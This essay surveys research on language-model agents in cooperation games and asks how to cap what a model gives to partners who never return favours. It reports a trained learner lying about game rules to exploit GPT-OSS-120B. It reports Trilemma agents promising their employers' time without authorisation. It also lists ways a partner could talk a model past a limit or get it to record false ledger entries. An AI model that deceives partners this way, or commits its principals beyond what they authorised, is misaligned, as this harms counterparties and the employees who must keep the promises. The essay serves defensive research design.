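Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that these models become free riders in public goods games, where each member pays into a pot that benefits everyone.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found one way this can happen. Their reasoning models often calculated the payoff from a single round. With Axelrod's payoffs, if the partner helps with probability p, refusing earns an average of 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, while helping earns 3p. Refusing therefore earns more in a single round whatever p is, but the calculation leaves out how a refusal affects later rounds.

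Jung and colleagues greatly reduced this problem in one model, Qwen3-8B, with a single sentence reminding it that the best move for one round may not bring the highest total over the whole game. Without the reminder, the model helped generous partners 53 percentage points more often than extortionate ones. With it, the gap was 80 points, and the model's help to generous partners stayed high throughout the match.

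Other results suggest that reasoning isn't the main cause. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The two Haiku versions cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and the two Gemini versions 28.5% and 26.5%. The developer explained more of the variation between models than reasoning ability did. In Jung and colleagues' single-round games with no information about the partner, the reasoning models helped 60% of the time and the others 20%. Free riding by reasoning models seems to depend on the game and the model, so a partner's ability to reason doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of how it will behave.

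### Populations of models

Differences between models can grow when strategies pass from one generation to the next. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired the agents at random. In each pair, the donor gave up as much as it chose and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors could see information about the recipient's reputation. The better-scoring half survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with the highest average scores, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and then groups of GPT-4o agents.

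All three models are now old, and later versions differ so much from them that the ranking is weak evidence about current models. The more lasting result is that a group's success depended heavily on which model its members ran on, even though the rules were the same.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a new design rather than repeating the earlier comparison. In this related donation game, no two agents meet twice, so nobody can repay a favour directly. Agents instead spread public gossip about one another. Keeping a separate balance for each partner does almost nothing to limit losses here, because a non-reciprocator starts with a fresh balance with every agent it meets.

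Gossip protects a group only if its members judge reputations well. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) derives a simple rule for groups, which is to help only while everyone in the group has a good reputation. Language models asked to judge reputations tended to be too forgiving. Even when given moral background, they were reluctant to approve of punishment when free riding first appeared. A giver that relied on such a model would be late to learn which agents do not return favours.

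### Stopping

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against programs such as tit for tat. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase could have more copies in the next. Each match had a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75% of ending after each round, and lasted at most 30 rounds. The models knew this probability and saw the match history.

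The 75% tournament shows how badly a model can misjudge when helping makes sense. With these payoffs, always helping a tit-for-tat partner is the best plan only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. In this tournament, it was a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped 2% of the time, while GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time and died out before the final phase. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so luck may partly explain exactly which models survived, but the gap in how often these two helped is too large to be luck.

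In the last tournament, three language models played against each other, a random player, and a program that estimates its partner's strategy. Immediately after an unreturned favour, Claude 3 Haiku helped again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%.

These rates can be used to estimate roughly how much an agent that never returns favours could take. The estimate assumes that a model starts by helping and then responds only to the previous round, at the same rates throughout. Affonso gives one figure for Claude Opus 4.6 after any refusal by the partner, so that figure appears in both columns.

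| Giver | Helps after an unreturned favour | Helps after both refuse | Favours taken in 300 rounds | In 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 155 | 1,545 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 72 | 710 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 44 | 428 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 14 | 136 |
| Count balance, k = 2 | | | 2 | 2 |

The estimates for the models are probably too high. The forgiveness rates come from short matches against mixed partners, and a model shown 50 refusals in a row may well become stricter. GPT-4o mini forgave only 16% of unreturned favours in an earlier tournament against mostly simple programs, with the same chance of the match ending. But even a very low rate of forgiveness leads to unlimited losses if it never reaches zero. Claude Opus 4.6 is far stricter than Claude 3 Haiku, but its losses would still grow tenfold if the game were ten times longer.

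Jung and colleagues tested five small language models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of four partners, two extortionate and two generous. Llama-3.1-8B was 28 percentage points more likely to help after its partner had exploited it than after both had helped, while Gemma-3-12B was 14 points less likely. Jung and colleagues conclude that models trained mainly to follow instructions comply passively and invite exploitation, but these were the only two such models they tested, and only Llama-3.1-8B helped more after being exploited.

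Extortioners are also an awkward test of whether a model stops cooperating soon enough to limit its losses, because they return some favours. As Press and Dyson's example showed, a player that gives in to an extortioner can earn more than one that refuses forever. A partner that returned nothing would give a clearer result.

### What talk can change

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it takes no resources to send and commits nobody to anything. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory, in which such messages can carry information when the two sides' interests are close enough. A non-reciprocator that has reached the limit wants another favour whatever the truth is, so the giver learns nothing from its plea. A giver that follows the theory would ignore the plea, but a language model may not, because it learns from people, who often respond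 to such pleas.

Direct evidence shows that false claims work on some models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round, and each holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then both propose how many coins to take. If their requests total more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

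If both ask for everything, each gets five coins. The player with the losing hand can do the other a favour by asking for none. It gives up 5 points and the other gains 50, so b is ten times c. The winning hand changes sides, so two players who always do this favour average 50 points per round, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to earn as much as it could from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which they kept fixed at a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to win at its partner's expense, partly by misstating the rules. When GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the learner held scissors, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get most of them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A learner trained against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning,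 found a similar advantage, though the researchers could run that test only once.

The model could have checked this false claim against the rules of the game. A claim about what the partner needs or would have to give up would be harder to check. The lie also changed the size of the favour. GPT-OSS-120B would have given up 5 points by yielding with a losing hand, but it gave up as much as 50 by yielding with a winning one. A giver that keeps a value balance could correct for this, because the game reveals both hands after each round and the giver could then record how many points it actually gave up. Its loss could exceed the limit by at most 45 points, the amount by which it had underestimated the favour.

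However, GPT-OSS-120B had no limit to enforce, so the experiment shows that talk can make a model give too much, but not that talk can move it past a limit. Akata and colleagues' evidence is also indirect. GPT-4 became forgiving when the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes, but that statement came from the researchers, and a partner with a motive to lie might have been less convincing. To test whether a partner can persuade a model to exceed its limit, researchers would have to give the model a running balance, let it reach the limit, and then have the partner plead for more.

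People may also respond differently when the partner is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) says that communication between people and AI in strategic games is almost entirely untested. Its experiment compares repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no messages, with one exchange of messages before each game, and with an exchange before every round.

Offers of future favours seem to have little effect so far. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated with each other on behalf of two employees, and 31 of 180 offered the other agent something in return, such as a review or a handover. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The other agent cited such an offer as a reason for agreeing in only one run.

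None of the employees had authorised these promises, although they would have had to keep them. A giver that counted such a promise as a favour received would be extending credit to someone who had never asked for it. The giver should record a favour only once the partner has done it.

### Training a model to resist exploitation

Ordinary training can make language models less cooperative. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models from several families to maximise their own points while playing against themselves. Before training, the models cooperated to some degree in the prisoner's dilemma, but afterwards they were all greedy. In the game Trust-and-Split, the trained agents truthfully told each other which hands they held, then both asked for all the coins. A developer who trains agents to get good results in negotiations could unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

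Piche and colleagues then used advantage alignment, the training method that rewards benefiting a partner after things have gone well, to train eight copies of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B from different random starting points. The table compares average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Player | Partner | Player's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
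| Trained to maximise joint points | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Trained to maximise joint points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained to maximise joint points were too generous. A player that yielded only when it held the losing hand would still average 25 against a greedy partner, so these agents must also have given up coins that they valued at 10. Agents trained with advantage alignment came close to the 27.5 that a greedy agent would have earned, and they scored much higher when paired with each other. They also took some advantage of the more generous agents.

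The remaining loss of 1.3 points per round could come entirely from the first round or build up throughout the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent lost only in the first round, before it had seen the partner refuse. If the same is true of Trust-and-Split, the average loss per round would shrink towards zero in longer games. If the agent instead gives a little away in every round, it would lose 390 points over 300 rounds and 3,900 over 3,000. Averages from games of one fixed length can't show which is happening.

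Piche and colleagues also froze the trained agents and had new learners try to exploit them, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the learners ended up cooperating, because that earned them more. This is much better evidence than a score against ready-made partners, though the learners were trying to earn points, not to do damage.

The method is still fragile. Two of the eight copies settled into greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three attempts broke down and the model began producing malformed text. The paper states that it tested robustness by experiment and offers no guarantee for the worst case.

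An easier option is to describe the rule in the prompt. Pant and Yu suggest having a language model average a partner's cooperation over a set number of recent periods and adjust its own behaviour within fixed bounds. This would make the model responsive, but the average leaves out older debts, so it doesn't cap the total. Prompts also work unevenly. When Piche and colleagues asked an untrained model to play something like tit for tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't achieve robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items.

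### Where to keep the limit

The alternative is to take the decision to refuse away from the model. The model chooses whom to help and how, but its actions pass through a separate program, which works like this:

1. The model proposes to do something for a partner.
2. The program works out the cost in a fixed unit, such as money or minutes of computing time.
3. It adds the cost to that partner's balance. If the result would be above L, it blocks the action.
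4. When the partner does something in return, the program lowers the balance by the value it can confirm.

The payment limits for AI shopping agents already work on a similar principle. The main advantage is that the program ignores what the partner says, so it will still refuse a favour over the limit if the partner convinces the model that it deserves one. The limit also still applies when the operator changes models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear in *Trilemma*, are newer than any model in Affonso's study. An operator could not have predicted their behaviour from that of their predecessors, but wouldn't need to if separate software enforced the limit.

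The weak point is recording what favours are worth. Much of what language models do for each other has no obvious value. If a partner sends back a review of some code, someone has to decide what the review was worth, and the natural choice is the model. A partner that can't argue with the program can then argue with the model about what value to enter. Suppose L is 2, each favour the model does is recorded as 1, and the partner persuades the model to record 100 useless reviews at 3 each. The partner can then take 302 favours without the recorded balance ever going above 2.

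The program can contain this by limiting how much unconfirmed credit it will ever accept from one partner. If that total is U, and nothing the partner sends does actual harm, then

true loss ≤ L + U.

With U = 10, the partner in the example could take 12 favours instead of 302. But an honest partner whose help is hard to measure would also reach the limit after 12 favours, however useful its reviews were.

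The guarantee covers only actions that go through the program. A model might still help a partner outside the program by giving away valuable information in a message or, like the agents in *Trilemma*, by promising its employer's time.

One argument for training the limit into the model is that a program uses only the record. When both partners need favours equally often, a count balance with a limit of 5 refuses about 9% of an honest partner's requests in the long run. No rule based only on the record can refuse fewer and keep to the same limit, because the count balance already grants every request the limit allows. A model could do better by using other information, such as the partner's reason for needing a sixth favour in a row. It could also recognise unusual forms of repayment that a program would miss, and respond sensibly in games such as Trust-and-Split, where it can't refuse to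 deal with the partner.

But the partner supplies most of that information, and a non-reciprocator can supply it too. A model that grants a sixth favour because of a good explanation will also grant it to anyone who can invent a good explanation. Training therefore has to make the model better at telling true explanations from false ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim that scissors beat rock, which suggests this may be difficult.

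On present evidence, separate software seems better than training for limiting how much a model gives, wherever the operator can measure the favours. But training can also teach the model to return favours, which the software can't make it do. If the model doesn't return them, cooperative partners will soon reach their own limits and stop helping it.

### An experiment to compare them

Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same model the same limit in four ways and seeing how partners get past it.

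| Where the limit sits | The most likely way past it |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | Persuading the model to ignore the instruction or lose count |
| In the model's training | Finding an argument that the training didn't cover |
| In software, with entries written by the model | Persuading the model to record a false entry |
| In software, with measured entries only | Asking for help that the software doesn't measure |

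Each version would face honest partners with equal needs, honest partners who repay in unusual ways, and exploiters trained to extract as much as they can through conversation. The researchers would have to set the true cost and value of every favour themselves, so they could measure losses without relying on any agent's ledger. They would run the exploiters for 300 and then 3,000 requests to see whether the losses level off.

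The case for separate software would be much weaker if, with a limit of 5, the trained model refused clearly fewer than 9% of the honest partners' requests and still lost no more than five favours to the exploiters, because it would then be using the conversation well. If it refused fewer honest requests but lost more to exploiters, it would only have a looser limit. If the software with entries written by the model lost about as much as the prompt alone, the problem would be the bookkeeping, and moving the refusal outside the model would have achieved little.

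Testing a trained limit would also take many trials. To be 95% confident that a model gives way less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. An exploiter's attempts aren't independent, because it learns from each one, so even that result would be little evidence of how the model would handle the next exploiter. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.
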